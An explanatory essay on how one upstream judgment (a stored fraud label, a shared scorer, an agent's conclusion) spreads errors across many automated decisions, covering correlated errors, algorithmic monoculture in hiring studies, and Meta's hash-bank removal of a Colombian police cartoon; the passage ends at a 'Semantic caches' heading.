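# Error propagation when many automated decisions reuse one upstream judgment

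## What does it mean for many decisions to rest on one upstream judgment?

In automated decision-making, error propagation is the spread of a mistake from one judgment to the later decisions that use it. Most systems rely on earlier judgments for at least some of their decisions. For example, a lender's software looks up a credit score that another company computed last month, and a firm training a chatbot uses a second model to grade the chatbot's answers. The more decisions use the same judgment, the more decisions a mistake in it can affect.

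Take an online marketplace. Its fraud-detection software examines a new seller, a shop for refurbished phones, and saves the label "suspected fraud" to the seller's account. Over the following months 1,000 decisions read that label: 600 about whether to release a payout, 300 about whether and where to show a listing, and 100 about whether to refund a buyer at once. Nobody examines the seller again. (The case is invented, and so are its numbers.)

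The fraud label is an upstream judgment: a classification, score or conclusion that a system produces once, or in one component, and that later decisions use. Each payout, listing or refund decision is a downstream decision because it takes an upstream judgment as an input. A decision can be both downstream of one judgment and upstream of other decisions. Suppose one of the 300 listing decisions puts the seller in the lowest "reliability tier", and 250 further decisions about advertising credit and shipping discounts use that tier without reading the fraud label.

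These dependencies form a graph, with arrows running from each judgment to the decisions that use it directly. The label has arrows to 1,000 decisions. One of those, the tier, has arrows to 250 more decisions that don't use the label directly. A judgment's fan-out is the number of decisions that use it directly, so the label has a fan-out of 1,000 and the tier has a fan-out of 250. A judgment's reach also includes the decisions that depend on it through intermediate steps, so the label has a reach of 1,250.

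The decisive count is the number of downstream decisions that would change if the judgment changed. A diagram of which decisions use the judgment doesn't show this number, because some of them may not depend on the result. For example, the marketplace may release small payouts to anyone, whatever the label. Suppose the label determines the outcome of 400 payouts, 150 listings, 20 refunds and 130 of the decisions that use the tier. Its decisive count is then 700, a little over half its reach. If a separate check on bank details would have held some of the same payouts anyway, neither check is decisive for them, because the money goes out only if both are removed. The decisive count is not necessarily a count of mistakes, since when the label is right, it is the number of decisions that the label put right.

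Real graphs are deeper than this one. In *Model Maps*, Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) traced by hand the models, datasets and tests behind 15 families of AI models and recorded 2,778 distinct dependencies. Some ancestors were nine steps from the finished model. The maps show what fed into what, but not how differently a finished model would behave if one ancestor had been different, so they come closer to measuring reach than decisive counts.

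### Three forms of sharing

The fraud label came from a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, usually after training on examples with known answers. The standard measure of a classifier is accuracy, the share of its predictions that are correct. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the example of 40 correct predictions and 10 incorrect ones, which is an accuracy of 80%. Accuracy counts every prediction equally, so a wrong label used in 1,000 decisions lowers it by the same amount as a wrong label that is never used.

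Once the marketplace has saved the label, the label is a stored verdict, a finished judgment about one item that the system applies again whenever the item, or something it matches to the item, reappears. Much of computing reuses results in this way. A cache, for example, stores earlier results that a program consults before doing the work again. IETF's *HTTP Caching*, the internet standard for web caches, counts a stored response as "fresh" if the cache can reuse it without checking back with the server that sent it. A response can be fresh even if the server was wrong when it sent it. An error in a stored verdict affects one entry, and the system repeats the error each time it reads that entry. This harms one seller, plus anyone the system mistakes for that seller.

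The classifier is itself a shared scorer, a model or rule that many decisions apply to different inputs. Suppose it has learned from old cases to treat a freight forwarder's address as a sign of fraud. It then mislabels sellers who have nothing in common except that kind of address. Someone reviewing the labels one at a time might think the errors were unrelated. Correcting one seller's record would not prevent the same error for the next seller with such an address.

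A reward model is a shared scorer for training. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, the most common kind reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number. It learns from pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other, on the assumption that the chance of preferring response *i* to response *j* is

P(i > j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)),

where r_i and r_j are the two scores. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of being the preferred response. The number then stands in for human preference while another model trains to raise it. One shared scorer can sit behind a great many products. Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026), in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, looked at which models had generated, rewritten, filtered or judged data in the ancestry of four recent releases. They found a single model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, in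 70 such uses.

A shared conclusion is a statement that a system reaches at one step and that later steps, agents or cases use as a premise. AI agents produce many of them. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* defines an agent as a system that perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy and uses tools as needed to reach a goal. Suppose the marketplace hands the phone seller's case to an agent, which writes in the case file that this shop and three others belong to the same person. A second agent freezes the three other shops. A third infers that the four shops' customer reviews are fake and deletes them. If the statement in the file is false, the later decisions lose their support, but a text search for the statement would miss them all because none of them repeats it.

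*Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same danger in software built on language models, where a system saves an intermediate result based on weak evidence and then uses it to justify later decisions. In the paper's worked example, an employee asks a company policy assistant whether to approve a laptop purchase for a contractor as an exception, but the passages the assistant retrieves cover employees and contain little about contractors. In a sound design, the assistant records this gap, and the record triggers another search or a warning to the reader. If one component passes on the answer without that record, the next user receives a firm conclusion with no sign that the evidence for it was weak. Xia and colleagues point out that human oversight at the end of the chain cannot restore a signal the software has already lost.

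In the marketplace, the three forms occurred in sequence. The classifier produced the stored label, which prompted the investigation that led to the agent's conclusion. Retraining the classifier would not change the stored label, and the other shops would stay frozen even if the label were deleted.

### Random and systematic error

The JCGM, the international committee behind the standard vocabulary of measurement, distinguishes two components of error by how they behave over repeated measurements of the same thing. Systematic error stays constant or varies predictably, while random error varies unpredictably.

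Automated judges often score an item only once, so research on them uses a different test to distinguish random from systematic errors. In *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on faulty graders in AI training, an error is random if it is independent of the question and the response, given the reward the response should have received. It is systematic if something about the response causes it, such as its layout or a particular word. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) makes much the same distinction. If we extend these definitions to judgments of every kind, a random error is unrelated to any feature of the input or response, given the true answer, and a systematic error recurs whenever the input or response has a particular feature.

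Errors can be random even if their rate depends on the true answer. Suppose the fraud classifier misses 10% of fraudulent sellers and wrongly accuses 1% of honest ones. Its wrong accusations are still random if the accused honest sellers are no more likely than other honest sellers to sell phones, live abroad or use a freight forwarder. If sellers with forwarding addresses make up most of that 1% but only a small share of honest sellers overall, the error is systematic.

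Whether a systematic error does damage depends on how the decisions use the judgment. Lambert's formula uses only the difference between two scores, so a reward model can overrate every response by the same amount without changing any comparison. If it overrates only long responses, it changes every comparison between a long response and a short one.

Storing a judgment blurs the distinction between random and systematic error. Suppose the classifier wrongly flagged the phone seller by chance. The label is a random error, but all 1,000 decisions that read it use the same wrong value, so for them it is as constant as a systematic error. Their mistakes are correlated errors, which occur together more often than independent errors would. Running the classifier again may not help, because a program with no randomness returns the same answer to the same input. Catching the error requires better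 evidence or a different judge.

### Why systems reuse judgments

Reuse can still make sense, most obviously because it saves money and time. Each time a web cache reuses a fresh response, it avoids a trip across the network and the user waits less. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) observe that firms which build on other firms' models and data get technology and expertise that would otherwise be prohibitively expensive. They add that these supply chains lack the modularity and spare capacity needed to isolate and correct failures easily.

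Another reason to share one judgment is consistency. If the payouts team and the listings team judged the phone seller separately, the marketplace could withhold the seller's money while promoting its goods.

Reuse can also make decisions more accurate. An analyst might spend an hour investigating the seller once, but no marketplace would pay for 1,000 such hours. Without reuse, it would get 1,000 hasty guesses instead of one careful judgment. Developers of AI models give similar reasons. Hong and colleagues found 1,014 passages in which developers justified a dependency, and the most common reasons were to include diverse data and to improve the quality of downstream results. Efficiency and established practice also came up often. Developers chose which reasons to publish, so convenience may well have mattered more than they reported.

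### Undeclared consumers

Machine-learning engineers have known about the risks for over a decade. In 2015, Sculley, Holt and colleagues drew on their experience at Google to list the ways a learning system becomes expensive to maintain, in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor of technical debt in 1992 to describe the extra work that moving quickly creates later. Two items on the list directly concern upstream judgments.

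One is the undeclared consumer, a system that uses a model's predictions without the knowledge of the team that runs the model. This can happen when the team makes its predictions widely available, through a live service or in files and logs, and engineers with a deadline use the most convenient signal at hand. The team then cannot change its model, even to improve it, without the risk of disrupting systems it has never heard of. In the terms above, the team does not know the fan-out of its own judgment, let alone the reach. Sculley and colleagues suggest that teams ask themselves what the "transitive closure of all data dependencies" is, meaning the full set found by following every dependency to its end.

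The other is the correction cascade. It starts when a team needs a slightly different prediction from the one an existing model provides, and trains a second model to adjust the first one's output. Suppose the marketplace's fraud score gives sellers of refurbished phones a risk of 0.5 when the true figure is 0.3. The payouts team builds a small model that subtracts 0.2 for these sellers, and holds payouts wherever the result exceeds 0.25. This works until the fraud team corrects its score to 0.3. The payouts model still subtracts 0.2, so the result falls to 0.1 and the marketplace releases money that it should have held. Other models may in turn adjust the payouts model's output. Sculley and colleagues call the end state an "improvement deadlock", in which making any one component more accurate makes the whole system worse. To avoid it, they advise training the original model to tell the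 cases apart, or accepting the extra work of a separate model.

Their paper reports engineers' experience and does not measure how common either pattern is. More recent work at least shows that the coupling persists. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) gives the example of a model that ranks promotions using another model's predictions of which customers are about to leave. A timeout in fetching data can be enough to shift both the predictions and the promotions. Different teams often run the two models. Even when everyone knows about the dependency, it causes delays. According to *Lightweight Ranking Heads* (2026), adding one task to an upstream model in a large recommender system changes the inputs of the downstream models, and gathering enough data to retrain them can take weeks.

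*From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) applies the 2015 terms of Sculley and colleagues to AI agents. Undeclared consumers become agents that rely on one another's outputs and memory with no specification of who needs what, and correction cascades become failures that spread through a group of agents. The mapping is conceptual and includes no counts of actual failures. It also broadens "correction cascade" from Sculley and colleagues' original meaning, a stack of corrective models that nobody could improve piece by piece, to any fix in one component that causes trouble in others.

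The best counts of these dependencies come from language model development. Adhikesaven and colleagues built a tool that traces dependencies through public documents, and confirmed 1,060 behind the four releases, in chains of up to eight steps. One chain leads to SmolLM3, a small open model from Hugging Face. Its training data included mathematical web pages selected by a classifier that was trained on ratings from one of Meta's Llama models. SmolLM3's own documentation does not mention Llama. The developers had not known about several of the dependencies. The total is a minimum, since the tool finds only dependencies that have been publicly disclosed.

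A company can be the undeclared consumer of its own output. Hong and colleagues report that Anthropic found the initial version of its Claude 4 model repeating falsehoods that Claude 3 had made up. Anthropic had unintentionally collected text by Claude 3 from the web as training data. Sculley and colleagues recommend access restrictions as a safeguard against undeclared consumers, but these restrictions work on files and services inside a company and offer little protection once the judgment is on a public web page.

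## Does sharing a judgment cause more errors, or does it bunch them together?

Suppose 1,000 decisions follow the fraud label on one seller, and the label has a 2% chance of being wrong. The marketplace could instead make an independent judgment for each decision, with the same 2% chance of error each time. Either way, the expected number of wrong decisions is 1,000 × 0.02 = 20.

Sharing a judgment does change how widely the number of wrong decisions varies. With fresh judgments, the number falls between about 11 and 29 roughly 95% of the time. With one shared judgment, it is zero 98% of the time and 1,000 the other 2%. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically stray from their average, is about 4.4 with fresh judgments and 140 with a shared one.

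Most real systems lie somewhere in between. Take N decisions, each with a chance p of being wrong, and let r be the correlation between the errors in any two of them. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of a single error is p(1 − p), and the covariance of each pair is r times that. The variance of the total adds up N variances and N(N − 1) covariances:

Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1)r p(1 − p) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r].

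When r is 0, the variance is 19.6 and the standard deviation is 4.4. When r is 1, the variance is 19,600 and the standard deviation is 140. Even a weak correlation matters when N is large. At r = 0.01, the standard deviation is 14.7, more than triple its value at r = 0.

The same formula shows how much extra judges are worth. If we average N correlated judgments, the result varies as much as the average of a smaller number of independent ones, namely

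N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

For example, if nine analysts review the same seller and their errors have a correlation (r) of 0.3, they count as 9 / 3.4, or about 2.6, independent analysts. A hundred such analysts would count as 3.3, and adding more could never raise the count above 1/r, which is 3.33. The formula covers only scatter. If all the analysts are equally too suspicious of phone sellers, averaging their judgments does not remove that bias.

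This assumes that the shared judgment is exactly as accurate as judgments made separately for each decision. If making it more carefully cut its chance of error to 1%, the expected number of errors would halve.

### When bunching does harm

The marketplace might not notice the bunching. Suppose it has 1,000 sellers and makes 1,000 decisions about each one, all based on that seller's label. If each label independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, about 20 sellers will be mislabeled. The overall error rate will stay fairly close to 2%, but those sellers will get the wrong decision every time.

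Whether bunched errors are worse than the same errors spread over everyone depends on how losses add up. If every wrong decision causes the same loss, the expected total is the same either way. But a seller can borrow for a week to cover one missed payout, and may go out of business if every payout is missed. If the loss grew with the square of the number of errors, the expected loss would be about 48 times as high with one shared judgment as with 1,000 independent ones. Losses can also grow more slowly than errors. One correction and one apology might settle 1,000 wrong decisions about the same seller, whereas 20 unrelated mistakes need 20 investigations. In that case bunching reduces the expected loss, and auditing one judgment instead of many is a further saving.

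Bunching also takes away a wrongly rejected person's chance of being accepted elsewhere. If ten lenders each independently turn away 20% of sound borrowers, only about one sound borrower in ten million will be rejected by all ten. If the lenders all use the same score and cutoff, one in five will be rejected by all ten.

A third harm is that disagreement no longer works as a warning. If two independent fraud checks each err 2% of the time, the second check contradicts 98% of the first one's mistakes, and someone can investigate. When two departments read the same label, they always agree, so their agreement is no evidence that the label is right. The same is true of AI agents that copy one another's conclusions.

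### How a more accurate algorithm can lower quality

In hiring, unlike in the earlier examples, one decision limits the next, because two firms can't employ the same person full-time. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a shared algorithm can then make the overall result worse, even if it is more accurate than the method each firm would otherwise use. The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where planting a single crop variety lets one disease destroy the whole harvest, but the paper's result doesn't depend on a comparable disaster.

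In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. A firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or use an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms pick in random order, and each hires the highest candidate on its list who is still available.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. Recruiters put the best candidate first 57.1% of the time, and the algorithm does so 59.8% of the time. (The rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard formula in which each wrongly ordered pair makes a ranking less likely, here by a factor of 0.5 for recruiters and 0.46 for the algorithm.) The average value of a firm's hire is then:

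| | Rival uses its recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiters | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

A firm gets a better hire with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore adopt it and end up with 6.18, less than the 6.21 they would have had if neither had used it. If the shared ranking puts the best candidate last, both firms miss her, whereas the second firm might still spot her if the firms ranked separately. In this example, both firms miss the best candidate 12.7% of the time with the shared ranking and 11.6% of the time with separate ones.

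Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower. They proved that, under two conditions, some algorithm more accurate than the recruiters will produce this outcome. One condition is that when two independent rankings disagree about first place, the first choice in each is still better on average than its second choice. The other is that the firm picking second does better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, but not in every model of ranking. In the Plackett–Luce model, which is also standard, it makes no difference whether firms share one ranking or use separate, equally accurate ones. In one simulation with 15 candidates, the second firm even did better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own.

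The effect is also small. The firms in the example lose about 0.5%, and Kleinberg and Raghavan give a case where the loss is about 4%. The paradox in the example appears only if the algorithm ranks the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Above that range, firms make better hires by sharing the algorithm than by using separate recruiters. The theorem therefore shows that accuracy for one user does not guarantee better results for everyone, but it gives little reason to reject an algorithm that is much better than the alternatives.

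### What happens in a larger market

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) extended the analysis to markets with many firms. In its model, each applicant has a true value, and firms see only that value plus random noise. Either all firms see the same noisy score, or each firm sees its own. There are fewer jobs than applicants, and applicants take their favorite offer.

With separate scores, an applicant gets a job if any firm's score for them passes a common cutoff. As the number of firms grows, applicants' highest scores rank them more reliably, and in the limit only the best applicants get jobs, even if firms don't share what they know. With a shared score, extra firms add no information, and a strong applicant with an unluckily low score is rejected by every firm.

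Peng and Garg's other results favor sharing. The same number of people end up without jobs whether firms use shared or separate scores, because the number of jobs is the same. Separate scores give each applicant more chances to impress someone, but firms respond by raising the cutoff. With a shared score, everyone who gets a job gets their first choice, since a score that is good enough for one firm is good enough for all. A shared score also gives people no advantage for sending more applications, which matters in college admissions, where applying costs money. They cite figures from the Common App, a US application service, showing that students who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

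The advantage of separate scores depends on extreme errors being rare. If they are common enough, the highest score mostly reflects luck, and Peng and Garg later found that firms using separate scores could then end up hiring at random. Their experiments on census data also gave mixed results. They treated people as applicants and used simple models to predict which ones had incomes above a threshold. In 47 of 50 trials in Texas, five firms using five different models chose applicants more accurately than they would have if they had all used any one of those models. In California, this happened in only 19 of 50 trials.

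### Four million job applications

Real hiring data has been scarce because companies that sell screening software rarely share it with outsiders. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained records from one such company, pymetrics, for *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026). The records cover 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

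Applicants to these positions play online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 1 and recommends those who reach 0.5. On average, it does not recommend 41.8% of applicants. The researchers could not see the employers' final decisions, but they count these applicants as rejected because employers are unlikely to consider them further.

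The company stores the game results and reuses them for any application within 330 days. If someone plays badly because they slept badly, those results can count against them for almost a year, even if every employer has a different model.

Bommasani and colleagues tested for uniform rejection, where someone is not recommended for any position they apply to. Some people would be rejected everywhere even if the models erred independently, so the researchers calculated a baseline. For an applicant to positions X, Y and Z, the baseline is the product of the three positions' rejection rates. If the actual rate of uniform rejection is higher, rejections are falling on the same people more often than chance would predict.

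The actual share of people who got no recommendation was higher than predicted however many positions they had applied to, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Of those who applied to four positions, 10% (about 3,600 people) got no recommendation, while a rough calculation from the average rejection rate would predict about 3%. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and 4% of them (about 21 people) got none. In the data, 84% of applicants applied only once.

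Forty-two models served more than one employer, but few people were assessed by the same model at different employers. So most of the clustering came from different models that one company had built in a similar way from the same games.

The researchers compared their results with an earlier experiment in which 83,000 fictitious applications were sent to 108 large US companies. Uniform rejections in that experiment were about as common as the baseline predicted, so Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the clustering may be distinctive to screening by a single vendor. I think this comparison is weaker than it looks, because the earlier researchers designed their résumés to be about equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability. Even independent employers would tend to reject the same weak applicants. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality, as they acknowledge,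 so they can't say how many of the uniform rejections were mistakes.

They also asked pymetrics to run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. But people apply to far fewer jobs than that. When the researchers simulated people applying to a plausible range of positions, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

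The study's other main finding is that racial disparities were larger in some positions than in the combined data. Under the "four-fifths rule" used by US regulators, a hiring process shows adverse impact if it selects one group less than 80% as often as the most selected group and the gap is statistically significant. Over all positions together, pymetrics passed: it recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But the rule applies to each job separately. When the researchers tested each position, 10.6% showed adverse impact against Black applicants and 5.3% against Asian applicants. These positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. If pymetrics had recommended both groups as often as the most selected group in these positions, it would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black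 applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants.

These figures cover only the roughly 40% of people who reported their race. Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but does not prove illegal discrimination. In Smith's *Q&A* (2026), an interview published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, co-author Sarah Bana guesses that behavior in the games acts as a proxy for race, and says that the study has no causal evidence. The study also does not show that sharing a vendor caused the disparities, because an employer that trained its own model on its own staff might well have produced the same ones.

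### Why changing vendors may not help

An employer could try to restore independence by choosing a different vendor, but this works only if the vendors' models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using many language models' existing answers to multiple-choice questions. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they had picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong answers. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing.

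Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others. Whatever the cause, the agreement makes a second opinion less useful as a check for an employer who buys one. In a more recent study, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

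Shared training data and inputs are likely causes of correlated errors. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained eight models to predict Californian house prices, leaving a different piece of information out of each. The models' errors were still moderately to strongly correlated, because nearly all of them had the most useful information, such as location and income.

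Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, with language models rating real résumés. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had chosen applicants at random. Some of the excluded applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so not all of these rejections were mistakes. In a second simulation, where each firm could hire one person, firms made the best hires when they all used recent models. Those models' errors were more alike than those of a random selection of models, but their greater accuracy more than made up for this.

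### The case for sharing

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the dangers are smaller than many people think. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper on the two firms. They first address exclusion. If every firm uses the same ranking, the person in second place loses the first job but gets the next one. As in Peng and Garg's model, the number of people without jobs depends on the number of jobs. A shared algorithm changes who is left out, but they see no general reason to expect it to exclude more members of any particular group. It might also make discrimination easier to detect, since there is only one ranking to examine.

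This is a good reply for hiring, but it depends on a fixed number of places. It does not apply to the phone seller, because a payout that the marketplace withholds from one seller does not go to another. A wrong label that blocks 400 payouts reduces the total number of payouts by 400. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that their argument does not apply to every field, and leave medicine and criminal justice for future work.

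Their second reply is that a shared algorithm can combine many judgments. In their simulations, firms hired from 1,000 candidates using one shared noisy estimate of each candidate, separate estimates, or the average of all the separate estimates. Firms did best when they all used the average, slightly worse with separate estimates, and worst with the single estimate. An ordinary shared algorithm therefore does worse because it contains too little information, which pooling can fix.

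Pooling works this well only if the estimates are close to independent, as they were in the simulation. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, averaging any number of them would be no more accurate than averaging 3.3 independent estimates. Pooling failed on the Colombian law benchmark, where a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model was right 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but it was often outvoted. Hedden and Raghavan also note that pooling may be impractical, since someone has to pay for the separate judgments.

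The objection Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling is that sharing can stop people from learning. Suppose 1,000 people choose one after another between two options, each taking the one with the better record so far. If they all see the same record, a few unlucky results at the start can make everyone abandon the better option for good. If they are split into groups with separate records, one of the groups will probably keep trying it. Hedden and Raghavan proved that, over a long enough period, a single shared record is more likely to leave people wrong about which option is better.

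Here, sharing a judgment both bunches errors together and hides the evidence that would correct them. A marketplace that stops showing the phone seller's listings will never see the honest sales that would have shown the seller to be trustworthy. But there are remedies. Online platforms already experiment by showing some lower-ranked results, and people with unusual tastes try things that others ignore. Firms can't all hire the top candidate, so they have to try other people.

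### Do shared AI errors reach human forecasts?

People can also share a judgment by asking the same AI model for advice. If they adopt its mistakes, the crowd will have fewer independent opinions. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for this effect on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the chances of future events.

Spiro first had three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, forecast 568 questions whose answers were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula above, three forecasters with that correlation count as about 1.2 independent ones. But part of the correlation is unavoidable. If two people independently give an event a 30% chance and it happens, both are off by 70 percentage points in the same direction, even if 30% was the best estimate anyone could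 have made.

Spiro then took 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and checked whether the crowd's forecasts moved toward the models'. They did, but they also moved toward the right answers, as forecasts usually do when more information comes in. After accounting for that, Spiro found no significant influence from the models (p = 0.36).

This is only weak evidence that the errors don't spread. The study had about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Spiro estimates that detecting one reliably would take about 500 such questions. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to defer to AI, because they are unusually skilled and the crowd was far more accurate on these questions than any of the three models. Also, the "after" forecasts were the first ones recorded from February 2023, when ChatGPT had been out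 for only about two months and none of the three models in the study was available yet.

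## How does a wrong stored verdict spread?

A wrong stored verdict, such as the phone seller's fraud label, spreads when a system reuses it. A person or program enters the label, and a matching rule determines which later cases it applies to. The system acts on each match, often automatically, until the label expires or someone removes it.

The matching rule can be strict or loose. If the marketplace matches on account number, the label affects one account. The marketplace might also apply the label to any account with the same address, to stop banned sellers from coming back under new names. That would catch more fraudsters, but it would also affect the phone seller's flatmate, who sells knitting patterns. So a stored verdict can be wrong from the start, or right about the original item but wrong about a later one that the system treats as the same.

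Take a verdict that is wrong from the start. Suppose S existing items match it on the day it enters the store, λ new matches arrive each day, and it stays for T days. The number of wrong actions is then

S + λT.

If the system checks only new items, S is zero. A looser matching rule raises S and λ, and an expiry date limits T.

Without an expiry date, a wrong verdict usually lasts until enough people complain. Suppose a website checks only new images, one in 20 affected people appeals, 98% of appeals succeed, and the company reviews an entry after 50 successful appeals. By then the entry will have caused about 50 / (0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 1,020 wrong removals, however popular the image is. An image that people post 200 times a day reaches that total in about five days, and if the review takes another month, the entry causes 6,000 more wrong removals. An image that people post once a day takes almost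 three years to reach the same total. A faster review would therefore prevent many wrong removals of the first image but very few of the second.

### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon version of the national police crest. It showed three officers beating a person on the ground, with the words "Bolillo y Pata" ("Baton and Kick"). Sixteen months later, Facebook's owner, Meta, removed the post because it matched an image in one of the company's Media Matching Service banks. This account comes from *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a ruling by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions.

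The banks store verdicts on images and videos. When reviewers decide that an image belongs in a bank, Meta converts it into a hash, a string of data that serves as a fingerprint. The system then searches other posts for the same hash. Depending on the bank, it can delete a match, cover it with a warning screen, or leave it alone because reviewers have already found the image harmless. Some banks check only new uploads, while others also scan old posts.

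The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), a US advocacy group, said in a comment to the Board that Meta probably uses perceptual hashing, which still recognizes an image after someone rotates it or adds a watermark. Larger changes, such as text across the picture, usually prevent a match. This rule is fairly strict, and it seems to have worked as intended on the cartoon. The mistake came earlier, when a reviewer put the cartoon in a bank for criminal organizations.

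Meta rejected the user's appeal, this time under its rule against violence and incitement, and later admitted that both decisions were wrong. Of 215 appeals against removals of the cartoon, 210 succeeded. Yet the cartoon was still in the bank when the Board took up the case, about a month after the user's post came down. Meta then restored the remaining posts and reversed the penalties on people's accounts.

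The total number of removals is not public. The Board learned the figure and called it significant even for a company of Meta's size, but Meta barred the Board from publishing it, saying it did not accurately reflect the quality of the matching system. The 215 appeals therefore give only a minimum for the number of removals.

### Why the safeguards failed

Meta had a safeguard against wrong entries. For this type of bank, two reviewers must agree before an image goes in. The ruling does not explain how the cartoon got through, but correlated errors are one possibility. If each reviewer wrongly condemns 2% of harmless images and their errors are independent, both will condemn the same harmless image 0.04% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the figure is

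0.02² + 0.3 × 0.02 × 0.98 ≈ 0.63%,

or about 16 times as high. Two people with the same training, looking at the same violent picture without its context, could easily make the same mistake. Even two independent reviewers would wrongly approve 400 entries for every million harmless images they judged.

Users then appealed, but each successful appeal restored only one post and left the upstream judgment in place, so the next person to share the cartoon had to file their own appeal. The Center for Democracy & Technology proposed that Meta tell users when a bank match has caused a removal, and let them appeal the entry itself. It also warned that reviewers might be more likely to remove a post if they knew it matched banned material. This could explain why the user's appeal failed, but the effect can't have been strong overall, since 210 appeals succeeded.

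Meta also had automatic alerts for banked images that went viral or led to many successful appeals. One reached the engineering team around the time the user's post was removed, but a month later nobody had reviewed the entry. The Oversight Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the people responsible for reviewing the entry, and Meta gave no date by which it would have acted. The alert did not suspend the entry, so the bank could keep removing the cartoon in the meantime.

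### What Meta changed

The Board recommended that Meta reassess entries that lead to many appeals, many of them successful. It also recommended that Meta set a time limit for removing harmless images once it has identified them for review, and publish the banks' error rates for each content policy.

In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, Meta agreed to carry out the first recommendation in part and to work toward time limits for every bank. Meta said some teams already used an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses an entry after a small number of successful appeals if successes are common enough relative to failures. After a review, staff can also move a harmless image to an "ignore" bank so that the system doesn't remove it again. For some established banks, teams pull out entries with high appeal rates within 48 hours.

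The Board asked Meta to publish the error rates, but Meta declined. It argued that figures for individual banks would be misleading because a later step can resolve an error from an earlier one. The cartoon case shows the weakness of this argument, since the later step restored 210 posts but left the cause of their removal in place.

In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta marked the recommendation on time limits as complete. When an entry gets an unusually high number of matches, the system now pauses enforcement so staff can review the entry. If they miss their deadline, the pause becomes permanent. Previously, an entry stayed active if nobody answered the alert.

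Under the new default, if reviewers are late, a truly dangerous image could lose its automatic removal just when many people are posting it. Failing to bank a harmful image is also an error, because victims may then have to search for and report every copy themselves. In *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024), the Oversight Board criticized Meta for not banking a fake nude image of an Indian public figure until the Board asked about it.

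It is hard to judge how well the new system works because Meta gave the Board its documentation confidentially, and the public report omits the deadline and any error rates. A trigger based on high volume will miss a wrongly banked image that only a few people post.

Meta keeps three lists of symbols associated with hate groups, and a stored verdict on one symbol can affect any image that contains it. One example is the Odal rune, a letter from an old alphabet that neo-Nazis have adopted but other people use innocently. Meta allows it unless specialists find a hateful context. According to the Oversight Board's *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations* (2025), Meta had not completed a systematic audit of two of the three lists. The Board asked Meta to automatically detect spikes in wrongful removals caused by symbols. Meta replied in *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* (2025)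 that its existing alerts already cover symbols in the relevant banks.

### Semantic caches

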